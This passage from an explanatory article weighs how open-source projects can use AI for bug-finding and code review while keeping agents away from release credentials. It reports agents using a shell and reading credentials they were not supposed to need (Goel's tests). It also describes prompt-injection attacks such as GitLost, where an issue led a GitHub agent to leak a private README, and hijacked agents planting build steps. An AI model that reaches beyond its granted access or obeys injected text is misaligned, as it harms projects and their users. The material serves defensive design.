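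This is why a rule about embargoed flaws should focus on whether a provider receives them at all. Under the text that won Debian's vote on AI tools, contributors should keep embargoed security information, private communications, keys and credentials from reaching outside AI services, unless someone has explicitly authorised it and it meets Debian's security and privacy requirements. Another option on the ballot would have banned cloud-based AI for such material without exceptions.

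Debian's version allows for a security team with a suitable contract, but it doesn't specify who can give the authorisation. The browser project should name that person in advance, because a maintainer who has two weeks to fix a serious flaw will be tempted to use whatever agent is already open. The project should also keep a local model ready for such cases, on a machine where the maintainer has already tested it on an old, published flaw.

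## What does a project lose by keeping AI out of its testing?

A project that keeps AI out of its testing avoids attacks on review agents and sends no code to a provider. But it can't use AI to find security flaws, and AI became much better at this in early 2026. The most detailed evidence comes from Firefox, where Mozilla's engineers used language models to find hundreds of flaws, some of them 15 or 20 years old.

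### How Mozilla's system finds a flaw

Mozilla's engineers first tried having older models, such as GPT-4, read risky code and report vulnerabilities, but this failed because too many of the reports were wrong. In February 2026 Anthropic sent Mozilla a set of real bugs. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how the engineers fixed them and then built their own AI bug-finding system on top of their fuzzing infrastructure.

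Each search covers one file or function, which the engineers choose using their own judgement and automated signals. The system starts a disposable virtual machine, tells an agent that this code contains a bug, and asks it to find the bug and demonstrate it with a test case. The agent reads the code, works out what might go wrong, writes a test (a web page, for example) and runs it in Firefox. If the agent is right, the browser may crash, or a tool called AddressSanitizer may report that the browser misused memory. The system discards suspected bugs that can't be reproduced.

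A model told that a bug exists is likely to report one even if there isn't one, so the instruction would be bad without the test. Running the test removes most of these false reports before a person has to read them.

The system also looks for ways out of Firefox's sandbox. Firefox runs websites in restricted processes, so an attacker who takes over one of them still has to break out. To imitate such an attacker, the agent may rewrite any Firefox code that runs inside the restricted process, but nothing outside it. One flaw it found let a hijacked process send any wallpaper image to the browser's privileged main process for decoding. An attacker could have escaped the sandbox by combining this flaw with a bug in an image decoder. Fuzzing rarely finds flaws of this kind.

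Once the bugs were found, Mozilla's staff still had to remove duplicates, judge severity, and write, test and ship the fixes. More than 100 people contributed code. The engineers started with Claude Opus 4.6 and later switched to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic initially gave only to selected organisations.

### What the number 271 counts

Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 bugs found with Mythos Preview. Mozilla rated the severity of 180 of them as high, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger a high-severity bug, while a moderate one requires unusual steps from the victim.

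Mozilla groups the bugs its own teams find under a few collective CVEs, which are entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, so the 271 bugs are not listed separately. Firefox 150 had three of these collective CVEs, covering 154, 55 and 107 bugs. The total of 316 is higher than 271 because the groups also include bugs that Mozilla found in other ways.

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs across all its April releases, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. The table shows who or what found them. Mozilla says only that the middle three groups were about equal and totaled 111.

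| How the bug was found | Fixes in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| The same system with other models | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

Mozilla's AI system therefore accounted for roughly four fifths of the fixes. April's total includes a backlog of old bugs, so it doesn't show how many the system would find in an ordinary month. A high rating also doesn't mean that somebody could have attacked users with that bug alone, since an attacker would generally need to combine several. Mozilla usually doesn't build working attacks to check, and instead assumes that any serious memory error could be exploitable with enough effort.

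All of this concerned code already in Firefox. In May, Mozilla planned to add the system to its pipeline to scan new patches too as they entered the code. It expected scanning patches to work at least as well as searching file by file.

### Why curl confirmed so few vulnerabilities

curl is a program and library for transferring data over the internet, with more than 20 billion installations. Its security team first decides whether a report describes a vulnerability at all. As Stenberg, who leads curl, explains in *Scrutinize our assessments*, a real defect with almost no security risk counts as "just a bug", and the others get a severity from low to critical.

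The share of reports to curl that described real vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025, which Stenberg attributes mainly to AI-generated junk. curl stopped paying rewards for reports at the end of January 2026. Within a few months, good reports had replaced the junk, almost all of them prepared with AI, according to Elektroniktidningen. By May, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026).

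Four AI-assisted searches of curl turned up few vulnerabilities among their findings. Someone with access to Mythos scanned the code in May. An engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week on it, finishing in early June, presumably using OpenAI's models, as Stenberg reported in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. AISLE, which sells an AI vulnerability finder, ran its system in August. In November curl received its first full report from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects.

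| Search | Reported | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May | 5 | 1 |
| Trail of Bits, June | 22 | 1 by 12 June |
| AISLE, August | 29 | 6 by 2 September, according to AISLE |
| OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 |

Most of the findings rejected in November were still real defects. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg counts 36 ordinary bugs among the 45, as well as three findings that weren't bugs and one that was completely wrong. The patch proposed for the completely wrong one would have introduced the vulnerability that the finding described. Earlier in the year, about 43% of all reports to curl were "just a bug". curl had also begun setting a higher bar for low-severity vulnerabilities, which partly explains November's low confirmation rate.

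Mozilla's results look so different from curl's partly because the two projects grade bugs differently, and partly because of what the programs do. Anyone can put up a web page and wait for a Firefox user to visit, so a memory error that a page can trigger is dangerous. Many of the AI findings in curl require an application to combine options in a way that no real application is likely to. In his October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg called AI "still weak at understanding security context". A test case can prove that a bug exists, but someone who knows how people use the software has to decide whether it matters.

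### What an empty list means

On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE then ran its own system and sent in 29 reports. Fort (2026) says in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that curl's team accepted six as low-severity vulnerabilities within days.

Fort works for AISLE, and his article ends with an offer to scan the reader's code, but he gives the six CVE numbers and says that curl credits him with all of them. curl's *vuln 8.8.0* credits Joshua Rogers of AISLE with finding a flaw that could expose login details in a web address. Stenberg names AISLE among the main AI tools behind 200 to 300 curl bug fixes. This evidence from curl confirms that AISLE finds real flaws, which makes Fort's account credible, but it doesn't independently confirm the score of six to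 zero.

That score is also a poor way to compare the tools. curl had already fixed what Mythos and Codex Security found earlier, and Fort doesn't say how long AISLE's system ran, what it cost or what happened to the other 23 reports.

The episode is better evidence about empty lists. Suppose a tool has a chance *q* of finding each flaw, independently of the others, and *k* flaws remain. The chance that it finds none of them is

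P(empty list) = (1 − *q*)^*k*.

If a tool has a 10% chance of finding each flaw and six flaws remain, the chance that it finds none of them is 0.9⁶, or 53%. Running the same tool again may help less than this calculation would imply, because the tool can keep missing the same flaws.

A more serious case followed three weeks later, on 15 September, when an Anthropic researcher used OSS Scanner to find what Stenberg calls one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. curl could keep using memory after releasing it, and a malicious server could in principle exploit this to run code on the computer of someone uploading a file. The attack needs so many conditions that a crash is much more likely, so curl rated the flaw high instead of critical. The earlier scans had missed the flaw, unless it was added after August. curl brought its next release forward to 14 October and fixed 21 other vulnerabilities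 in it, according to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026).

A search that finds no vulnerabilities is more informative if the project can see what the tool tried. Mozilla saw many attempts in its logs to escape the browser's sandbox by tampering with certain shared JavaScript objects. They all failed because Mozilla had already made those objects unchangeable. This was evidence that the defence worked, which an empty list of findings can't provide.

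### AI review at systemd

systemd starts and manages the other programs on most Linux systems. Its developers use Claude to review proposed changes before they merge. In version 260, systemd's *claude-review.yml* runs Claude in a job whose GitHub token can only read, and a separate job posts the comments. Claude starts one agent for each commit (a recorded step of the change) and tells it to leave out anything it is unsure about. The agents work from a copy of the project without the proposed change, so a stranger's configuration file isn't there to load. Members' pull requests get a review automatically, while a stranger's gets one only if somebody at the project asks for it.

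In March 2026 a group of users asked systemd to ban AI-generated code, mainly over licensing and quality concerns, and the developers refused. *systemd Rejects Call to Ban AI Code* (2026) quotes Lennart Poettering, who created systemd, as saying that Claude's reviews had gone from "95% slop" to "80% really good" and had recently found real vulnerabilities. Another maintainer, Luca Boccassi, had introduced a bug while responding to comments from human reviewers, and four core maintainers looked at the code and missed it. When Boccassi later ran the review bot out of curiosity, it flagged the bug immediately.

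Poettering's percentages are an impression, and Boccassi's story is a single case. In *systemd has gone down the path of LLM code reviews*, an Arch Linux forum user replying to system72 gave a counterexample involving two bugs in systemd's boot program. The AI noticed that an error check was reversed but missed a second bug that correcting the check exposed. Both cases support using AI as an additional reviewer, but neither supports dropping a human one. curl's maintainers use AI reviewers in the same way, and Stenberg says their merges would be worse without them.

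systemd's refusal of a ban didn't lower its demands on contributors. systemd's contribution guidelines treat AI like any other text-processing tool and require contributors to understand and explain their code. Contributors who can't do so may lose the right to contribute. An earlier rule, in systemd's *AGENTS.md*, told contributors to name the model as a co-developer, but the current guidelines forbid crediting AI that way.

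### The time it takes to read the reports

Stenberg says each report takes hours to days to assess, and better reports take longer. If one report arrived each day and took four hours, assessment alone would take 28 hours a week. Some of this work is wasted on duplicates, because many people run similar tools on the same code and find the same flaws.

curl's maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026 so that they could rest. Since 26 October they have handled low- and medium-severity flaws in public, hoping that more people will help. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to use those flaws before a fix ships. Under curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, only high and critical ones stay private.

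Poor AI-written patches also take up reviewers' time. Lorenzo Stoakes, a senior reviewer of the Linux kernel's memory management, gave up several of his areas and said such patches were now about half of what he saw, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*.

A project can't avoid this work by refusing to use AI, because outsiders will send the reports anyway. It may also have less control, because a project that runs the search itself can decide how many findings to review each week, remove duplicates first and start with its riskiest code. Stenberg had some of this control over the 45 findings in November, because they arrived in one batch and he could pass them to his team over several days.

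Scanning can still be a bad use of a small team's time. In his talk, Stenberg quotes an estimate by Contrast Security, which sells security software, for a scan of a large business application. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, but reviewing them would cost about $128,000 at half an hour each. A project should therefore judge a tool by how many flaws worth fixing it finds per hour of review. If November's results are typical, OSS Scanner may find too few to justify curl's review time, and Stenberg says the project may reconsider taking part.

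### Attackers can use the same tools

Stenberg argues that a project that doesn't use AI analysers gives attackers time to find and exploit the flaws it has missed. This is hard to dispute for an open-source project, since a ban applies only to the project's contributors and anyone else can download the source and scan it. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the load balancer HAProxy, considers embargoes pointless for flaws that widely available tools can find, because somebody else may publish the same flaw the next day.

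Published fixes also help attackers. Stenberg reports that as soon as curl announces new vulnerabilities, researchers give the fixes to AI models and look for similar mistakes in nearby code. An attacker can do that too, so a project would do well to run this search itself before it publishes a fix.

But scanning first doesn't guarantee that a project will find what an attacker would. In August, different tools gave different results on the same program, and an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw. Still, each serious flaw the project fixes is one fewer for an attacker to use, which is a strong argument for searching the code with AI. That argument doesn't extend to running AI near release credentials, because an attacker with a copy of the source doesn't have those either.

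### What a public copy of the code is enough for

Most of the benefits don't require access to the project's pipeline. The table assumes an open-source project.

| Use of AI | What it needs | Does it need the pipeline? |
|---|---|---|
| Searching existing code for flaws | The public source | No |
| Confirming a flaw with a test case | The source and a machine that can build and run it | No |
| Reviewing a public pull request | The source and the proposed change | Only to start automatically or post comments |
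| Checking every change before it merges | The same, plus a way to hold up the merge | Yes, but the model needs only read access |
| Comparing findings with confidential reports | The private bug tracker | No, but it exposes embargoed flaws to the model |
| Investigating a failure that occurs only on the project's machines | Their logs, and perhaps the machines | Usually |

None of these uses requires a release credential. A volunteer at the browser project could run a search like Mozilla's on a rented machine that holds only the public source and an API key for the model.

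Keeping AI out of the pipeline mainly delays its checks. If a volunteer scans the latest code every Sunday, a flaw merged on Monday can reach six nightly test versions before the next scan. The delay matters much less for a stable release several weeks later, as long as someone reads the results first.

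## Which arrangements keep AI help away from the power to release?

An agent with a copy of the public source can find a flaw and write a fix without any access to the pipeline. In the design below, the agent submits the fix as a patch, a text file that lists which lines to remove and which to add. For safety, the project treats it like a patch from a stranger.

### From a crash report to a signed update

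Suppose the browser project gives the malformed-image crash to an agent. The agent works on a virtual machine that the project creates for this task and deletes afterwards. The machine holds the source, the crash report and the image. The agent can compile the browser and run tests, but it has no token that can write to the repository. It can connect only to the model provider, through a proxy on another machine that holds the model key. If the crash report contains a prompt injection, the attacker can still influence the patch, but finds nothing to steal and no way to push code.

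The machine should contain no secrets, because protections for shell commands may not cover the agent's other tools. Microsoft (2026) found that the file-reading tool in Claude Code Action could read the model key. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.128 of Claude Code.

When the agent finishes, a short script that uses no AI collects the patch and checks it against fixed rules. For this bug, the script could reject any patch with more than 200 changed lines, any link or binary file, and any file outside the image library. This keeps a hijacked agent from changing a pipeline definition or the configuration file that the next agent will follow. A maintainer adds the malformed image to the tests by hand, because the XZ attacker hid code in similar test files. Text in the patch can't change how the script applies its rules, but the script can't detect harmful code in a permitted file.

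Next, a test job applies the patch on another fresh machine. Running the tests means running whatever the agent wrote, so this machine has no credentials either. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that copying a stranger's code onto a machine doesn't execute it. The danger starts when a later step, such as an ordinary build or test command, runs that code. The tests remove patches that don't work before a reviewer sees them, but a new vulnerability that no test covers will get through.

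A maintainer then reads the patch. Some tasks need wider limits than this one, and if a patch touches a build script, a dependency list or a test, a second maintainer must also approve it. GitHub can enforce this through a file called CODEOWNERS, which lists the required reviewers for particular files. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security nonprofit, recommends such rules for agents' changes. It also recommends special care in reviewing any file that runs automatically during a build, installation, test or deployment. Reviewers could catch a build script that searches for credentials only once the release job runs, but a flaw that both maintainers miss goes into the browser.

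After the merge, a new machine builds the browser from the repository. It restores no cache and accepts no files from the agent's job or the test job, so a poisoned cache like the one at TanStack would have no effect. GitHub's read-only cache rule is no substitute, because a workflow can opt out of it. The build still includes every flaw in the merged source and any backdoor in the compiler.

The finished program goes to a signing job that has its own identity and starts only after a named person gives approval. The job checks the program's hash, signs the file and uploads it without running any of the project's code. This keeps the signing key away from any step hidden in the build. However, the job will still sign a harmful program, and people who independently rebuild the program won't notice the harm if it comes from the source code, because their copy will match.

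Unless a sandbox fails, an attacker who completely controls the agent can now reach users only through a patch that passes the script's checks and the tests and gets past the reviewers.

### The principles behind the design

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the permissions that the task requires. Goel tested what an agent does when it has more permissions than it needs. In one scenario, the agent needed only to read and write files but also had a shell, which it used in four of ten runs. In another, the agent's environment contained credentials, which it accessed in all ten runs. Even these few runs are a good reason to remove a permission instead of telling the agent not to use it.

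Separation of duties means that no person or program can complete a sensitive action alone. In the browser project's design, an agent writes the patch, a maintainer approves it, and a separate identity publishes the result. GitHub's usual settings don't fully separate these roles, because anyone who can write to a repository can also start its workflows. GitHub (2026) describes rules that let the owner specify which people, apps and bots may start workflows. With such a rule, an agent's account could push code to a branch but not start workflows. The rule might also have stopped the Red Hat attack, if the employee whose account the attacker used wasn't allowed to start workflows.

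Two rules of thumb help a project decide which permissions are dangerous together. Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can leak the data if a stranger's text contains the right instructions. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" widens the last property to include changing things such as files or settings. Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of the three properties unless a person supervises it or some other reliable check applies.

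| Agent | Reads strangers' text | Can reach private data or systems | Can change things or send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline's sorting agent | Yes | Yes, including a model key and a shared cache | Yes |
| The browser project's agent, working on a public bug | Yes | No | Only through a patch |
| The same agent, working on an embargoed flaw | Yes, if an outsider reported the flaw | Yes | Only through a patch that stays private |

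Embargoed flaws need the most care. Outsiders report many of them, so a report can contain a prompt injection, and the agent needs the secret details to write a fix. Only the third property can be removed, which is another reason to use a local model for this work.

An agent that follows the Rule of Two can still do harm. If it reads a stranger's text and writes code, it can plant a backdoor without access to private data, so somebody still has to review what it writes.

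### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows, announced as a public preview on 11 June 2026, is a ready-made system that includes much of this design. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) says the system's engineers assumed that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, use unintended channels, and misuse permitted ones.

GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes an agent that runs in a container on a temporary virtual machine. A second container holds the agent's model key and forwards its requests to the provider, and a third holds the credentials for other tools. The document warns that the forwarding container doesn't distinguish the agent from other code running beside it, so an attacker could still run up the project's bill.

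The limits on output matter most for releases. By default, the agent can request one pull request per run, which a separate job creates as a draft. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* gives default limits of 100 files and 1,024 KB per patch. A ten-line fix needs far less, so the browser project would lower both limits.

GitHub also refuses patches to certain protected files unless the project changes the setting. These files include pipeline definitions, agents' configuration files, and the dependency lists of many common languages. The published list doesn't name Makefiles, CMake files or Cargo files, which control how C++ and Rust programs are built. In a browser written in those languages, a hijacked agent could add a hidden step to one of these files without triggering the rule.

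The project can close this gap with a list of allowed files. GitHub then refuses changes to any file not on the list, even ordinary source code. A pattern that allows a whole folder also allows any build file inside it, so for the image library, the project could allow only files whose names end in .cpp or .h.

The job that scans the agent's proposal for attacks also relies on AI. By default, it uses the same AI engine as the main agent, according to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, so persuasive text in a patch could fool the same model twice. The project can choose a different model or add conventional scanners. If the check crashes, GitHub blocks the changes, which is the right default for a security tool. However, a workflow's author can switch the check off with one line.

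In public repositories, a further filter by default shows the agent only content from owners, members and collaborators. But an agent that sorts bug reports has to read what strangers write, so GitHub says to turn the filter off for that task, which leaves the agents most exposed to prompt injection without this protection.

In July 2026, the security company Noma published an attack on one of these workflows and named it GitLost. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes the workflow, which started when somebody assigned an issue. The workflow read the issue's text and posted a comment in reply. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. An issue written by Noma led the agent to copy a README file from a private repository into a public comment.

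The attack needed only the permissions the workflow already had. The agent posted its comment through the official output route, and a filter that removes passwords and tokens wouldn't block an ordinary README. The workflow had all three parts of Willison's trifecta.

The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports the researchers' view that no change to the code can fix the problem. But Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* attributes the leak to a workflow with too many permissions and a guardrail that attackers could bypass with persuasive wording. Both explanations are reasonable. Attackers may always be able to manipulate a model, but restricting which files an agent can read prevents it from publishing the others.

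The most reliable fix is therefore to give the agent a token that works on only one repository. The workflow also has a setting for which repositories the agent may read, but this is a weaker limit because it defaults to "all". GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* adds that this setting can only narrow the access the workflow's tokens already give.

Workflow authors can also deliberately bypass the main protections by giving the agent direct write permission or adding custom jobs that the output limits don't cover. A security-sensitive project should treat each of these exceptions as a change to its release process and have two people review it. It can also make the write job wait for a person's approval. GitHub enforces that wait outside the workflow's logic, so the agent can't override it.

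### How many patches people can read

Human review depends on how busy maintainers are, while fixed rules and separate machines do not. In his October talk, Stenberg said that the number of open-source maintainers isn't growing as fast as the number of vulnerability reports. At curl, he has seen a surge in those reports but not in ordinary pull requests. But maintainers who spend more time on reports have less time to review patches, and a project that runs its own coding agents gives them more patches to review.

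Suppose three volunteers maintain an anonymity tool and have 15 hours a week between them for review. An ordinary patch takes one person half an hour. A patch that touches build scripts, dependencies or tests takes two people an hour each. If *f* is the share of patches in this sensitive group, the average patch takes

(1 − *f*) × 0.5 + *f* × 2 hours.

When *f* is 20%, the average reading time is 0.8 hours, or 48 minutes, per patch, so the volunteers can read 18 patches a week. If their agents produce 30, the volunteers have to leave 12 waiting or cut the average reading time to 30 minutes. These figures are invented, but any project can substitute its own. The number of patches that agents may submit is effectively a security setting, and GitHub's default of one pull request per run doesn't control it, because it doesn't limit the number of runs.

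Agents also make patches harder to review by changing things nobody asked them to change. A reviewer who expects a fix to the image decoder may miss an altered test further down. OWASP calls missing such changes the most common failure in reviewing agents' work, though it gives no figures. Reviewers miss other bugs too, as four systemd maintainers did, so this doesn't establish that AI-written code is harder to check overall.

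A second reviewer, like a second rebuilder, helps most when working independently of the first. If both reviewers start from the agent's description of the patch, they are likely to overlook the same things, so the second should read the changed lines before the description.

A project can also measure how often its reviewers miss faults. With the reviewers' consent, someone could add known faults to 20 patches on a private branch and count how many the reviewers find. If they find 16, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is 58% to 92%. This is too wide for comparing two reviewers, but the volunteers could use it to decide whether to rely on review as heavily as this design does.

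A 2023 guide to protecting pipelines from the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recommends a two-person rule for code updates, along with least privilege and fewer long-lived credentials. The 2022 version of the Secure Software Development Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also calls for separate and protected development environments. Both documents predate today's coding agents, so neither addresses whether an agent's approval can count toward the two-person rule.

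The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) hosts SLSA, whose build levels require separation between builds but have no rules specific to AI agents. In 2025 the foundation also published advice on writing security instructions for AI coding assistants. Good instructions may improve the code, but they don't limit what a hijacked agent can reach. OWASP, whose advice isn't official, tells projects not to accept an AI's review in place of a person's.

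### The four degrees compared

The table assumes an open-source project that builds and signs its releases in separate jobs, except where an agent runs in those jobs.

| | No AI use | AI on developers' machines only | AI in test and review jobs without release credentials | AI in release jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks closed | Prompt injection against the project's own tools | Prompt injection against agents in the pipeline | Theft of release credentials by an agent, if jobs share no caches or files | Only those that the sandbox stops |
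| Attacks left | Stolen accounts, malicious contributors, undeclared AI-written code | The same, plus harmful patches from a hijacked agent and theft from a laptop without a sandbox | The same, plus misled AI reviews and leaks through comments | The same, plus publication of a false release |
| Confidentiality | Good, if contributors follow the rule | Depends on each developer's account and settings | The project chooses the provider and what each job can read | Signing keys and release logs may also be within reach |
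| Defects missed | Probably the most | New flaws, until somebody's next scan | Probably the fewest, because AI checks each change before the merge | About as many as with AI in test and review jobs |
| Labour | Manual searching, plus reports from outsiders who use AI | Keeping sandboxes in order and reading agents' patches | Maintaining the workflows and judging their comments | The same, plus close supervision of every release |
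| Computing cost | Ordinary tests and fuzzing | Subscriptions or a machine for a local model | A model run for most changes | Slightly more |

The entries for missed defects are judgements. Mozilla's results make it likely that a project without AI misses flaws it could have found, but they don't show how much a project loses by scanning weekly instead of before every merge. The case against AI in release jobs is clearer, because using AI there exposes the signing key without helping to find more flaws.

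### A volunteer privacy tool and a company

The three volunteers would do best to use AI only on their own machines. They don't have time to maintain agent workflows, and a mistake in one could expose people who depend on the tool for their safety. One volunteer could scan the public source each week in a virtual machine without keys and bring the others only findings with a working test. The volunteers would accept at most 18 patches a week, from people and agents together, and postpone the rest. They would have to keep agents from changing build scripts and dependencies, so that the two-person reviews go to changes that people wrote.

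Maintainers can strengthen the pipeline without adding AI to it. curl's maintainers already use several measures that suit a small project. Stenberg lists read-only pipeline jobs, strong two-factor login for everyone who can commit code, signed and reproducible releases, and a ban on binary blobs. The maintainers also check their workflow files with zizmor, a program that looks for security mistakes in pipelines.

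From 2 December 2026, GitHub plans to close one common security hole for the volunteers by blocking the pull_request_target trigger by default in public repositories that have no policy of their own for such events. The volunteers should still check their other workflows, because GitHub warns that a job started by a comment can be just as dangerous if it has access to secrets and runs a stranger's code.

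The volunteers also have to decide who may release. If one person can both approve the last patch and start the signing job, an attacker who steals that person's account can publish a false version. With three people, they can require two to take part in every release, as long as the third can step in when someone is ill or on holiday.

A company with a security team can go further and run AI in its test and review jobs. It can pay for one business account, choose what each job may read, and assign someone to check the results. The AI agents would comment on every change before it is merged but could not approve it. A staff member would start the review of any change from an outside contributor, because running agents only for trusted authors stopped every attack by strangers in tests by Isbarov and colleagues.

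The company can also divide the work between teams. Developers would write and approve changes, the security team would control the rules for agents, and a small release group would be able to start the signing job. The agents' accounts would not be on the list of accounts allowed to start release workflows. The security team would handle embargoed flaws outside the ordinary pipeline, using a local model.

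The company's extra staff won't help if the agents produce patches faster than people can read them. The company should therefore track how long reviewers spend on each sensitive patch, and pause the agents when that time starts to fall.
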